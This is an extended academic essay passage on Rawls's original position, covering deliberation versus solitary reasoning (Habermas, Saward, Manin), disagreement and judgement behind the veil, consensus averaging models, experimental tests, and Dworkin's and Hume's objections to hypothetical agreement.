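In his 1995 reply, Rawls relies on the distinction between the parties and you and me. He denies that the parties' unanimity leaves the decision to a philosopher. He treats the original position as a device that citizens use within a discussion they carry on over many years, singly and in associations of every kind. They judge whether the device represents fair conditions and whether they can believe the principles it produces. If they cannot, they may revise or reject the device. Rawls calls this discussion an "omnilogue" and says that it has no experts. Students of philosophy take part as citizens among others.

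Habermas had also urged Rawls to describe only a fair procedure and leave the substance of justice to those who take part. Rawls replies that no procedure is free of substance, including Habermas's own. An ideal discussion that is open to all and treats everybody's arguments equally already expresses values such as equality and impartiality, which also need defending. For example, someone who thought that property owners deserved more say would be unlikely to accept the rule against appealing to one's own class position.

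Rawls answers the objection that citizens inherit a finished argument by saying that no actual constitution is perfectly just. Citizens can keep asking whether theirs is just, and can amend it.

The reply refutes the charge that Rawls claimed an expert's authority, since anyone is free to object to his principles. But it does so by moving the deliberation out of the original position. Rawls tries to show only that we argue with one another, not that the parties do. It therefore matters a good deal whether the reasoning he expects from us is something we do together.

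### Saward's rejoinder

By the turn of the century, many people counted Rawls as a deliberative democrat. According to Chambers, in *Rawls and Deliberative Democracy*, a version of the theory that drew on Rawls, chiefly through the work of Joshua Cohen, came to dominate the early literature in English. Rawls himself implied that a well-ordered society would be a deliberative democracy, as Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, points out. Saward thinks that Rawls is not a deliberative democrat and cannot be one. He calls a conception of democracy deliberative if it has four marks:

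1. Representative citizens formally and actually deliberate before any vote.
2. There is evidence that public support for free deliberation works in a range of forums outside the state.
3. The formal deliberation has a definite effect on the outcome, so that one can justify the decision by arguments that were prominent in the debate.
4. The formal deliberation meets minimum standards of equal respect and inclusion.

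Saward then examines the places where Rawls seems to ask people to reason together and finds that in each of them people reason alone. One is reflective equilibrium, which each citizen seeks alone. As Saward reads Rawls, no particular citizen even has to seek it, because it is enough to know that reasonable people would reach similar conclusions if they tried.

The other is public reason, Rawls's later idea that on fundamental questions citizens and officials should rely on political values that others could reasonably accept, not just on their own religious or philosophical doctrines. Saward breaks Rawls's account of legitimacy into steps. Reasonable people who know that they disagree about religion and philosophy find certain principles acceptable. They therefore endorse a constitution that embodies those principles, and the state exercises power legitimately if it follows that constitution.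 All this reasoning happens before any public decision, and each person can do it in her own head. Saward also notes that Rawls has citizens "ask themselves" which laws would be reasonable, and that he refers to the reasons we would give for our political actions "were we to state them".

These are fair observations about Rawls's language, but Saward's conclusion is too strong. Public reason limits the reasons people may offer one another, and such limits would be odd if nobody offered reasons. In the passages that Saward quotes, Rawls applies public reason to legislative floor debates, political campaigns and the courts. Rawls also gives citizens a duty of civility to explain their positions to one another. Saward sees this duty as a way to restore the control over the outcome that Rawls lost when he stopped relying on identical parties. Perhaps it is, but citizens who fulfil the duty still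 give one another reasons.

Saward takes his account of reflective equilibrium from Rawls's 1971 book. In his reply to Habermas, Rawls describes a fuller version, which a society reaches when all its citizens affirm the same conception of justice and each has taken into account the reasoning and arguments of every other. This requires other people to have made the arguments, but it does not require an assembly, because a citizen could read them in a library.

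Another problem is that the four marks describe a way of governing, but Saward applies them to the original position and reflective equilibrium, which are ways of justifying principles. A philosopher could work out alone that every society ought to have citizens' assemblies, open forums and equal speaking time, and a society that followed her advice would have all four marks. Only the third mark causes trouble for Rawls, because if the principles of justice are not open to debate when citizens meet, their deliberation has no effect on the most important decision.

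### Standards that citizens did not choose

Some critics conclude from this that any theory is undemocratic if it applies standards to democratic decisions that were not themselves democratically decided. Weithman has defended Rawls's kind of contract theory against this charge. *Democracy and justice*, a comment on his defence, agrees that the theory escapes the charge, but not for Weithman's reasons.

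The objection is hard to sustain when we consider people who lose votes. Suppose Ana and Ben, after a long and courteous discussion in which Chloe has her full say, vote that Chloe should do all the cleaning. Chloe thinks this is unfair. If fairness were simply whatever a proper discussion produces, she would be mistaken about what the word means. To say that the vote went wrong, she needs a standard that does not depend on the vote. She might say that nobody would agree to have one person do all the cleaning if they didn't know who that person would be.

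Chloe's use of this standard isn't undemocratic, since the others can still reject it. The charge is stronger when someone can enforce a standard against the majority, as constitutional courts can. Rawls invites the charge to some extent when he calls the judiciary the exemplar of public reason. But that is an objection to giving judges so much power, and one could accept it along with everything Rawls says about the parties.

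Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, goes further and treats moral judgement as central to deliberative politics. He starts from the legal scholar Frank Michelman's contrast between deliberative politics, in which equals exchange arguments and their votes pool judgements about a common question, and strategic politics, in which people vote to promote their own interests. Estlund wants a clearer distinction, because otherwise hardly anyone would admit to being on the strategic side. He argues that deliberative politics applies judgement to moral questions that can have true answers. He therefore doesn't count Gauthier's view as deliberative, since Gauthier holds that a just outcome is whatever the right procedure produces. He thinks the label suits Rawls better. On Estlund's account, citizens have something to deliberate about because their decision might be wrong.

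### Whether a person can deliberate alone

Saward's case depends on reserving the word "deliberation" for discussion between people, though he knows it can also mean a person's own reflection. The political theorist Robert Goodin had suggested that much of the deliberation in a mass society has to happen inside people's heads, because millions of people cannot all talk to each other. Saward replies that spoken exchange is central to deliberative democracy and that inner reflection can in no way substitute for it.

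His view, taken generally, conflicts with ordinary usage and with Estlund's point that even a purely strategic agent deliberates about which means to choose. That is still calculation if her aims, information and rule for choosing are all fixed. But Chloe was deliberating alone when she lay awake and changed her mind about the lodger.

Manin would agree with this description of Chloe. Niesen explains that Manin's model was the assembly of ancient Athens, where a few orators spoke and a large audience listened and voted. The orators did not try to change each other's minds, and each listener weighed the speeches privately, without having to discuss them with the others. For Manin, public debate gives individuals the materials they need to convince themselves, and its legitimacy does not come from people persuading one another. Unlike Habermas, who looks for agreement, Manin expects people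 to go on disagreeing and to settle the matter by a procedure such as a majority vote.

Niesen points out that, oddly, a system of institutions could count as deliberative on this view even if no two people in it ever deliberated together. In *Deliberation, Democracy, and the Systemic Turn* (2015), Owen and Smith doubt that theories which look for deliberation in a whole system still express deliberative democracy as a political ideal. Saward would presumably share their doubt. But one cannot use Manin to argue that the parties fail to deliberate because each reasons alone.

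Manin does insist on opposition. He distinguishes debate, in which speakers attack each other's proposals, from discussion and conversation, in which they need not. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, Manin (2017) argues that free speech and a diverse membership are not enough to make people confront opposing views, so somebody has to arrange the confrontation. According to Niesen, if nobody disagrees, Manin would have a society invent an opponent, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. *L'autodestruction de la démocratie du public* (2026), an essay on the French website La Grande Conversation, reports that Manin also claimed in his late work that discussion makes people more polarised and more conformist where no institution provides for such debate.

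Rawls therefore could not meet Manin's objection by having the parties talk. A hundred people with the same aims and information would only confirm one another's views. A single chooser who seriously considered the case against her favourite principle would come closer to deliberating than they would.

Rawls has the parties compare the conceptions of justice in pairs, and nothing prevents a party from looking for the strongest objections to each. Real people need opponents because they are bad at finding the faults in their own opinions, but Rawls stipulates that the parties do not have this weakness. The philosopher who works out what they would choose still has it, and he can adjust the description of the original position until it gives the answer he hoped for. Rawls says openly that we want to define it so that we get the desired solution. Manin's reasons for wanting an adversary therefore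 support Habermas's complaint about the theorist more than they count against the parties.

Rawls did have adversaries, and his later corrections about maximin and rational choice show that he listened to them. This exchange could not have happened inside the original position. Rawls weighed the objections himself but needed other people to make them, which is close to what Manin describes. Those people, however, were mostly professors. The omnilogue is open in principle to every citizen, but nobody organises it. If Manin is right that opposing arguments do not reach people without help, most citizens will never hear the case against the principles they live under.

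None of this answers the objection about fixed aims, because that objection does not depend on how many people are reasoning or on whether anyone contradicts them. A party who hears every argument will still want more primary goods rather than fewer. She can't find out, as Chloe did, that she was wrong about what she wanted. Rawls can say that she leaves such discoveries to the citizens and secures the freedom and means they need to make them.

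Whether that is enough depends on how well one can predict what people would conclude from a debate they have not had. In Niesen's summary, Manin held that deliberation leads voters to what they would have liked to say and do if they had known the opposing evidence earlier. If a theorist could work that out alone, the debate would be unnecessary. Ben might well have guessed that Chloe would miss the meals, but it is much harder to guess what the members of a whole society would come to want from work or family life after hearing each other out.

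## Disagreement and judgement behind the veil

Rawls assumes that the parties will all rank the conceptions of justice in the same order. If their reasoning were pure calculation, this would be easy to explain, since anyone who got a different answer would have made a mistake. But Rawls came to describe their reasoning as a balancing of considerations, and careful people often weigh the same considerations differently. The more the parties rely on judgement, the less certain it is that they would agree.

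### The limits of moral geometry

Early readers took Rawls's hope for a moral geometry seriously. In *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, a review of the first edition, Feinberg quoted the phrase and called the book "unremittingly rationalistic in spirit". He meant this at least partly as praise, since he also compared the book's ambition to that of Spinoza, Locke and Kant.

In 2001, Rawls explained his aim by comparing his argument with the economic theory of demand. If we know a household's income, its tastes and the prices in the shops, the theory implies what it will buy, namely the combination of goods it likes best among those it can afford. The premises already contain all the psychology we need. Rawls wanted the choice of principles to follow from the description of the parties in the same way. Suppose a reader rejects average utility because she imagines the parties as unusually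 timid. Rawls's description gives them no special dislike of uncertainty, so she has added a premise without noticing. Aiming at a deduction helps us catch such premises and see which ones we have to defend.

Rawls then gave two reasons why nobody can fully achieve this. First, there are indefinitely many considerations for and against each conception of justice, so one that nobody has examined might change the balance of reasons. Second, even the considerations we have examined must be weighed against one another by judgement, which reasoning can inform and guide but not replace. An economist could draw a curve showing how much of one value a person would give up for another, but the curve would only record a judgement that person had already made. In 1971, Rawls had regretted that his own reasoning fell short of the rigour of geometry. Thirty years later, he thought that any such argument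 would fall short, and he did not consider this a defect because practical reasoning works this way.

*Veiled Deliberation* tries to show where the deduction fails. It argues that one can defend the basic liberties and their priority in broadly Rawlsian terms if the parties use a practical syllogism, an inference from an aim and a way of achieving it to a decision. A party might reason that she may turn out to have a faith she could not give up, that only religious liberty would protect it, and that she should therefore secure religious liberty. But such reasoning cannot settle conflicts between liberties. If newspapers want to publish evidence that could prejudice a jury, one syllogism supports protecting the press and another the defendant. It is hard to see how anyone could decide this case without weighing the liberties against each other, which Rawls hoped to avoid.

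*Veiled Deliberation* also argues that Rawls's case for the difference principle fails outside a simple setting with two groups. An example with three groups suggests why. Suppose institutions B give the groups 30, 40 and 50 units, while institutions D give them 31, 32 and 80. The difference principle selects D because the worst-off group gets one unit more, but the middle group loses eight units while the best-off group gains thirty. Rawls knew such cases were possible, though he expected that arrangements which help the worst off by rewarding the best off would usually help the people in between as well. When they do not, a party who might end up in the middle has a reason to object. She has to weigh a possible loss of eight units against a possible gain of one at the bottom, and maximin does not help her do this because it ignores the loss.

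Rawls describes the parties as "artificial persons", characters in our thought experiment, so they have only the judgement that we give them. If we stipulated exactly how a party weighs each consideration, her choice would be a calculation, and we would have done the judging when we chose the weights. If we left the weights open, anyone who entered the original position would have to use her own judgement. She would then be deliberating, but someone else might choose different principles.

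Rawls needs to avoid this result, since he considers it essential that the parties reach the same judgement. The veil of ignorance gives them all the same information, but that ensures agreement only if there is a single correct way to weigh the information, or if we have stipulated one.

### The difference principle against a guaranteed minimum

The parties need judgement most when they compare the difference principle with restricted utility, Rawls's name for the mixed view that maximises average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 20, institutions B again give the three groups 30, 40 and 50, and institutions C give them 25, 45 and 65. The difference principle selects B and restricted utility selects C. Both keep everyone above the minimum, and C has the higher average, so a party may well wonder why she should prefer B.

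The obvious answer is that B is fairer to group 1. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the parties are not moved by moral intuitions about fairness. They choose whatever best serves their interests, so the defender of B has to appeal to something they want. Rawls and his defenders offer four considerations:

1. Publicity. In a well-ordered society, everyone knows the principles and the reasons for them. Under C, people in group 1 can find out that they have 25 instead of 30 so that others can have more. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick allowed that the true morality might have to be known only to "an enlightened few", but the parties must choose principles that can be made known to everybody.
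2. Stability. The parties want principles that citizens will continue to support out of a sense of justice, even after a war or an economic crisis.
3. Self-respect. Rawls thinks this may be the most important primary good, because few things seem worth doing to someone with no sense of her own worth. The parties therefore want institutions that support it.
4. Reciprocity. The parties have an interest in developing and exercising a sense of justice, which will be easier if the better off do not gain at their expense.

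The argument from stability depends on a distinction Rawls drew in 2001 between two ways people react when the strains of commitment are too great. Some become resentful and ready to use violence, while others withdraw into private life and grow cynical, and the principles of their society no longer mean anything to them. Rawls grants that a decent minimum would prevent the violence, but he doubts it would prevent the withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a growing supply of labour that pushes down the lowest wages. Business owners and middle-class consumers benefit, and restricted utility permits this as long as nobody falls below the minimum. The workers would know that society had accepted their loss for the sake of other people's gain.

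This is a plausible account of how some people would feel, but the four considerations are less independent than they look. Publicity matters here mainly because people who know the reasons for their position may resent it, and resentment is also what threatens stability and self-respect. If the worst-paid workers minded little or not at all that others gained at their expense, the considerations of publicity, stability and self-respect would all lose much of their force. Reciprocity would keep its appeal as a moral idea, but the parties don't respond to moral ideas as such.

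Much therefore depends on how people react to living near a guaranteed minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the low political participation of the poorest people in existing welfare states. This evidence is not strong, because poor people may not vote for other reasons, such as long working hours or candidates who offer them nothing, and because existing welfare states do not provide the equal opportunities that restricted utility also requires. Rawls also lets the parties rely on common sense and scientific conclusions only when these are uncontroversial, and a sociologist could dispute this one.

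Another argument for the difference principle is that it supplies a definite standard. Under restricted utility, people can argue indefinitely about how high a minimum a decent life requires, and those who pay for it will keep trying to lower it. But the difference principle leaves open the empirical question of which economic system does most for the least advantaged, so two finance ministers who both accept it could disagree just as long about the top rate of tax.

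Rawls changed part of this argument because the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron found a mistake in it. Rawls had claimed that people who favour restricted utility might be tacitly using the difference principle to decide how high the minimum should be. Waldron answered that they could instead set the minimum to meet the basic human needs essential for a decent life. Rawls admitted his mistake and revised his argument to show why meeting basic needs would not be enough. He still preferred the difference principle, but he now had a new alternative to weigh it against.

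Rawls concluded that the balance of reasons favoured the difference principle, though less clearly than it favoured his two principles over unrestricted utility. He also admitted that the difference principle might have little support in the public culture of his time. If a party recognises all the considerations he does, but chooses C because she expects less withdrawal and cares a little more about the higher average, it is difficult to say what she has done wrong.

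The comparison does involve a limited kind of deliberation. In Rawls's account, the parties first select principles without considering emotions such as envy and spite, and then ask how citizens who grew up under those principles would feel. If the principles would produce so much envy that people no longer wanted to act justly, the parties have to reconsider and may choose different ones. Thinking about other people's psychology can therefore change the parties' conclusion, but not what they ultimately want.

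### Disagreement without self-interest

The Indian economist Amartya Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne claims it because she is the only one who can play it, Bob because he is poor and has no other toys, and Carla because she spent months making it. None of them disputes what the others say about themselves. Sen suggests that a utilitarian would probably side with Anne, an economic egalitarian with Bob and a libertarian with Carla.

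Suppose three adults have to settle the quarrel, and none of them has anything to gain from the decision. They may disagree just as much as the children. Asking each adult to imagine that she will turn out to be one of the children, without knowing which, need not resolve the disagreement. A libertarian among them can say that people should keep what they make, and that this would be true even if she turned out to be Bob.

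Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that Rawls's veil eliminates disagreements that come from self-interest but leaves deeper moral ones like these, which take on a different structure. Ben could hold out for a lower rent by threatening not to sign the lease. The adults judging the children's quarrel have no threat to make and no better deal to hold out for. Each has only an opinion about who should get the flute and perhaps some respect for the others' opinions, so a theory of bargaining does not describe their problem very well.

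Rawls could reply that his veil also hides the parties' moral and religious convictions. A party does not know that she is a libertarian, so she cannot insist on Carla's right to the flute. She can only ask which rule for distributing such things would secure her more primary goods. She might still favour letting people keep what they make, if this encourages them to make more flutes.

This removes the disagreement among the parties, but the libertarian will complain that it does so by ignoring her reason. She thinks Carla should keep the flute because Carla made it, whether or not this leads to more flutes. Rawls accepts that she can raise this complaint with you and me, who are outside the veil. If the parties reject libertarian principles, he says, libertarians must object to the design of the original position, for example by arguing that it leaves out something essential. The disagreement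 then continues among people who know what they believe.

Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, doubts that the veil can produce a consensus even among the parties. He distinguishes a compromise, in which people with conflicting interests find a trade that benefits them all, from a consensus, in which their goals are shared or at least compatible. Since the parties know only that they want more of the primary goods, Rawls has to assume that these goods are neutral between the different aims people turn out to have, but Kis denies that they are.

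Consider someone who wants to live in a small farming village with little trade. If he becomes richer than he would like, he can give the money away, but he can't give away his neighbours' money, and if they become rich, they may buy up the land and build holiday homes on it. A party who might turn out to be this farmer can't assume that she would be better off if everyone had more income. The objection seems less troubling for liberties such as freedom of conscience, which people need for almost any way of life. Kis thinks the problem is the idea of a contract based on consensus, but Rawls might be content with goods that are less partial than any alternatives.

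Even if everyone wants more of every primary good, they may disagree about how much of one to give up for another. Rawls gives the basic liberties priority over economic gains. A party who accepted this would not trade her freedom of speech for a higher income. But if this priority isn't built into her aims, she has to work it out herself by judging how much each good is worth to someone who knows nothing about her own life.

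Philosophers disagree about which principles the parties in the original position would choose. Gustafsson thinks the parties would reject the difference principle, and Motchoulski and Smolenski think they would accept it. One of these answers may be wrong, but neither side is arguing to protect its own income.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

Muldoon and colleagues propose using models of consensus to resolve disagreements behind the veil. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed the best-known model, chiefly for disagreements about facts, such as how many units of a product a firm will sell. Each person gives an estimate and divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgement. Each person then replaces her estimate with her weighted average of everyone's estimates, and the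 group repeats this until its members agree.

Suppose two parties, Ida and Max, disagree about how much weight liberty should have compared with economic benefits. Ida says 0.2 and Max says 0.8. Ida puts a weight of 0.7 on her own view and 0.3 on Max's. Max puts 0.6 on his own view and 0.4 on Ida's. If *x* is Ida's current view and *y* is Max's, their views in the next round are

*x*′ = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*

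*y*′ = 0.4*x* + 0.6*y*.

In the first round, Ida moves to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and Max moves to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. They then apply the same weights to their new views:

| Round | Ida | Max | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.560 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.488 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.005 |

In each round, Ida crosses three tenths of the distance between their views and Max crosses four tenths, which leaves three tenths for the next round. Since Ida moves three units for every four that Max moves, they meet three sevenths of the way from her original view to his, at 0.2 + 3/7 × 0.6, or about 0.46.

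The result is below the midpoint of 0.5 because Ida gave Max less respect than he gave her. If she had put 0.95 on her own view and 0.05 on his, they would have met at about 0.27. If she had given him no weight at all, Max would have ended up at her original 0.2. In this model, being stubborn therefore moves the result closer to one's own view. Lehrer thought giving everybody else a weight of zero was dogmatic, and often it is, but Ida might have good reasons to think Max is wrong.

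The whole process is a calculation in the sense used so far. Anybody who knows the two views and the four weights can work out the result, so Ida and Max don't have to meet. Neither of them learns why the other holds a different view. If they gave each other reasons, Max might point out that people without a free press cannot find out whether their government is distributing income as it promised. Ida might then realise that she had been treating liberty and economic benefits as more separate than they are. Max might realise that his argument was stronger than he had thought, and they could both end up at 0.9. Averaging could not have produced this result, because an average of 0.2 and 0.8 always lies between them.

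It is also unclear why they should average more than once. If the question is factual, Ida took Max's opinion into account in the first round. She learns nothing new about the facts when he moves closer to her, so she seems to be counting his opinion twice. Repetition is easier to defend when people disagree about what they value and want to agree. When friends are choosing a restaurant, for example, each may give weight to the others' wishes because she cares about her friends. She still cares after the first round, and if one friend keeps insisting on Thai food, the others learn how much it matters to her.

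The parties are not friends, so they can't give each other weight out of affection. They do have a reason to reach some agreement, since they fall back on general egoism if they fail. But if Ida accepts 0.46 to avoid that, she is compromising and may still think the right figure is 0.2.

Someone could reply that Ida and Max should respect each other's judgement as far as it is reliable. *Veiled Disagreement* proposes that we measure how reliable each person is in all the circumstances of the disagreement, but behind a veil that keeps us from considering which view is our own. Ida could not then give her own view a weight of 0.7 merely because it was hers. If she and Max considered the same evidence and found themselves equally reliable, each would give both views a weight of 0.5, and they would agree on 0.5 after one round. But it is hard to know what evidence they could use. We can check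 whether someone's sales forecasts came true, but to check her record on the value of liberty we would already have to know how valuable liberty is.

Averaging works even less well when one of them gives liberty absolute priority. Suppose Max holds that no economic benefit could justify any loss of basic liberty, which amounts to giving liberty a weight of 1. If Ida still gives it 0.2 and they respect each other as before, they will settle on about 0.54. Although this is closer to Max's view than 0.46, it gives up the priority he was defending, because a large enough economic benefit could now justify a loss of liberty. A similar problem arises in the quarrel over the flute. The adults could average the weights they give to need, skill and labour, but a libertarian who thinks Carla owns the flute does not regard her claim as one factor among three.

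People could still deliberate before averaging. They might argue for hours about the value of liberty and whose judgement to trust, and use the model only to settle any remaining disagreement. This could be reasonable for a committee that has to reach a decision. But the model covers only what happens after the argument, and the parties would need some reason to argue.

### Groups that discuss the principles

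The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer thought that philosophers should ask impartial people what they would choose instead of guessing. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), they argue that Rawls and Harsanyi failed to agree because each reasoned from his own point of view. One person may be unable to appreciate other people's values and experiences well enough to predict what they would decide together. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that no laboratory could reproduce ideal impartiality, but think one can come close enough to be useful.

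Their optimism rests partly on how easily people recognise gross unfairness. One need not be Chinese, they write, to feel outrage that a peasant had to sell his child to buy aspirin for his sick wife. Agreeing on the fairest arrangement is much harder, and they hoped that discussion would help. They wanted to know whether groups could agree unanimously on a principle of distribution, whether different groups would choose the same one, and whether it would be Rawls's, Harsanyi's or something else.

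In the basic experiment, five people discussed principles for distributing income before they knew what their own incomes would be. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, as the difference principle requires, or to maximise the average. They could also choose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. If they all agreed on a principle, the experimenters used it to select a distribution of incomes, and chance determined each person's place in it and how much money she took home. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the first experiments in Poland.

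The groups reached agreement with little difficulty. Most chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose the difference principle. Their favourite principle closely resembles restricted utility, the alternative that Rawls found hardest to argue against.

Researchers later used a similar design with 470 people at two sites in the United States. After a group had chosen a principle, its members corrected spelling mistakes in three rounds of work. The experimenters converted each person's performance into a yearly salary and redistributed the salaries according to the principle. Only 11 per cent of participants ranked maximising the lowest income first among the four principles. The guaranteed floor was much more popular, with an average rank of about 1.6, where 1 is the best.

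For 58 per cent of the participants, the group's decision matched the preference they had before the discussion. Some of the other 42 per cent may have heard a good argument and changed their minds, while others may just have given in. The figure doesn't show how many did each, so it is weak evidence that the discussion involved much joint argument.

Microphones also recorded how much each person spoke. In a group of five, an equal share would be 20 per cent of the talking, but individual shares ranged from 1 to 58 per cent. Habermas would hardly accept that everyone had an equal chance to speak, although quiet people sometimes have little to add. Manin might be more concerned about whether anyone argued for the difference principle. When so few people favour a principle, a group can easily agree to reject it without hearing the best argument for it.

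The guaranteed floor may also be popular partly because it makes compromise easy. A group that chooses a floor must also set its level. If one person wants 10,000 dollars and another wants 20,000, they can settle on 15,000 without either persuading the other. The difference principle includes no comparable amount to compromise on. Unanimity about the floor could therefore come from joint argument, from bargaining or from something like the averaging that Ida and Max did.

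Rawls could object that the participants were not behind his veil. They knew their sex, their religion, their politics and whether they liked taking risks. Like Vickrey's immigrant, they were ignorant only of their incomes. They were also playing for small sums and even the worst result would do them little harm, so they had none of the reasons for caution that Rawls gave the parties. And nobody had to live for decades on the lowest income, knowing that others had more because of it. If Rawls is right that people in that position eventually withdraw from public life, a short experiment is unlikely to detect it.

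These differences make the experiments a poor test of what the parties would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also need a further argument that what people choose is fair, since a group can be impartial and still overlook something. But the results still count somewhat against Rawls. The participants were free to consider reciprocity, self-respect and resentment, and most of them still preferred a floor. If Rawls said that they had weighed these considerations badly, he would have to explain how he could tell.

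The experimenters also had to decide what would count as an impartial situation, and people disagree about that too. *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?* (2020) compared how people ranked principles of distribution with how they ranked different descriptions of the original position. Some prominent contract theorists had expected the two rankings to correlate, with egalitarians, for instance, preferring the description that leads to egalitarian principles. The study found no robust relationship. Two people might therefore agree about which version of the original position is fairest and still disagree about which principles should result from it.

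## What a hypothetical agreement can justify

Even if we knew which principles the parties would choose, we would still need a reason to live by them, because none of us has been in the original position or agreed to anything there. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what the parties' choice could prove, leaving aside the dispute over what they would choose.

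### Agreements that nobody made

Dworkin argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract gives people a reason to keep its terms even if signing it was a mistake. If Ana signs a lease after miscalculating what she can afford, the landlord still has a fair claim to the rent. But if she would have signed the lease and nobody offered it to her, she owes him nothing.

People sometimes argue from what someone would have agreed to. Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first can reply that the other would have accepted a rule to throw in such hands if anyone had raised the matter before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a vivid way of saying that the rule is so obviously fair that nobody would object without money at stake.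 If the winning player could show that the rule was unfair, his imaginary agreement would add nothing to the case against him.

In another of Dworkin's examples, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would sell it for 100 dollars on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted 100 dollars on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday. The original position, taken as an argument from consent, makes the same mistake, because it holds people who know their talents to terms they would have accepted when they didn't know them. Dworkin allows that a doctor may give blood to an unconscious man who would have consented, but this is because the man's hypothetical consent shows what he wanted at the time of the transfusion.

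Dworkin distinguishes two meanings of the claim that the principles are fair because they are in everyone's interest. Backing the horse with the best odds is in my antecedent interest, while backing the horse that wins is in my actual interest. A party who follows maximin may have an antecedent interest in institutions B, which give the three groups 30, 40 and 50. But B is not in the actual interest of someone in group 3, who would have had 100 under A.

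A defender of Rawls might say that the veil of ignorance only removes unfair options. Dworkin answers with a dilemma. If an option is obviously unfair, we can reject it without imagining any parties. If it isn't, the veil does more than remove unfair options, because it changes which institutions are in people's interest. The dilemma overlooks unfairness that is real but hard to see. An examiner who sincerely tries to be fair may still mark her favourite students too generously, and she would find this out if someone hid the names on the essays. Hiding the names gives us a reason to trust the marks, though it isn't what makes an essay good.

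Rawls says that we should take an interest in the parties' agreement because the conditions of the original position are ones "we do in fact accept", or would accept after reflection. The original position brings these conditions together and helps us see what follows from them. Rawls never claimed that the agreement itself binds us, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position gives us no duties that we don't already have. If its conditions express our deepest convictions about justice, we are committed to the resulting principles, whether or not we like them.

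"Committed" is slightly too strong, because someone who finds the principles unbelievable can give up one of the conditions, and logic alone doesn't determine whether she should. But if the principles do follow from the conditions, she can't consistently accept the conditions and reject the principles.

Dworkin then asks which convictions the device expresses. He calls it a halfway point in a deeper theory, and looks for that theory in the veto that a contract gives each person. If raising average welfare were our fundamental goal, we would have no reason to let one person block an arrangement that raised it. If our fundamental duty were to obey God, we would have no reason to settle what is just by consulting people's interests. A veto makes sense if people have rights that do not depend on any goal or duty. Dworkin argues that the basic right in Rawls's theory is a right to equal concern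 and respect in the design of political institutions. The parties don't choose this right, because we have already granted it by stopping them from favouring their own class or ideals.

This explains why a critic of Rawls cannot simply object that nobody actually agreed to anything. But the right to equal respect is very abstract, and Dworkin admits that a utilitarian could claim to respect it by counting everyone's welfare on the same scale. We need further arguments to get from this right to the original position as Rawls describes it.

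### Whether the agreement does any work

David Hume had earlier objected to John Locke's view that political obligation rests on consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Hume asked why we should keep our promises and answered that keeping them is useful to the public. Obeying the government is also useful to the public, so we can justify obedience by that usefulness directly, without appealing to a promise. Hume's objection is broader than Dworkin's because it applies to actual agreements as well as hypothetical ones.

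Hume's argument is easy to adapt to Rawls. The parties agree to religious liberty because anyone might have a faith that she could not give up. If this is a good reason for religious liberty, it seems just as good before the parties agree.

T. M. Scanlon thinks the original position is unnecessary. In his contract theory, we ask which rules for regulating behaviour no one could reasonably reject. The people we imagine know who they are and want to be able to justify themselves to one another. Suppose they are comparing B with institutions C, which give the groups 25, 45 and 65. Someone in group 1 can object to C because she would have 30 under B, where everyone else would have at least 40. Someone in group 3 can object that he would have 15 less under B, while she would have only 5 less under C. We then have to judge whose objection is more reasonable. Scanlon thinks this is the question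 that matters for justification, and that imagining self-interested people behind a veil distracts us from it.

Rawls feared that people who knew all the particular facts could agree on only a few obvious cases, leaving a "weak and trivial" conception of justice. Scanlon's test does seem to give a clearer answer about bonded servants than about B and C. But Rawls's parties also need judgement to choose between B and C, so the veil does not make that case much more definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Rawls may be underrating his own arguments here, since those about publicity, self-respect and the strains of commitment already rely on how reasonable people in society would react.

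In the same entry, Freeman sketches the beginning of an answer for Rawls. Questions of justice arise because people pursue different interests, so an agreement about justice ought to represent those interests. That seems right, and it explains why interests matter to justice, but not why we should imagine choosers who care about nothing else, since Scanlon's people can also represent their interests by stating them as objections.

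In a more ambitious reply to Hume, Freeman compares the agreement to a rule of inference in a formal proof. We need rules of inference to get from axioms to a theorem, so it would be peculiar to say that the rules play no part because the axioms supply all the reasons. He argues that the agreement likewise connects the moral reasons we build into the original position with the principles that result from it.

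Suppose a lease says that the landlord may charge a fee if the rent is late, and the rent is late. We infer that he may charge a fee. We need a rule to make this inference, but the rule isn't a further fact about the rent. The analogy succeeds against Hume to this extent, since it shows that something can be indispensable to an argument without being one of its reasons.

But a rule of inference applies to any subject, including rent and geometry, and we can accept it without holding any view about justice. The claim that we should accept whatever self-interested parties would choose behind a thick veil is moral and controversial. Anyone who doubts it has to be given an argument for it, so it looks more like an axiom than a rule of inference.

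The analogy also fails where the parties have to use judgement. People who correctly apply a rule of inference to the same consistent premises cannot reach incompatible conclusions. But two readers could accept every condition of the original position, apply it without error, and still choose differently, one B and the other C, because they weigh the considerations differently. If Rawls then says that the parties would agree on B, he is reporting his own judgement that the reasons for B are stronger, and the agreement does not help him infer B from those reasons.

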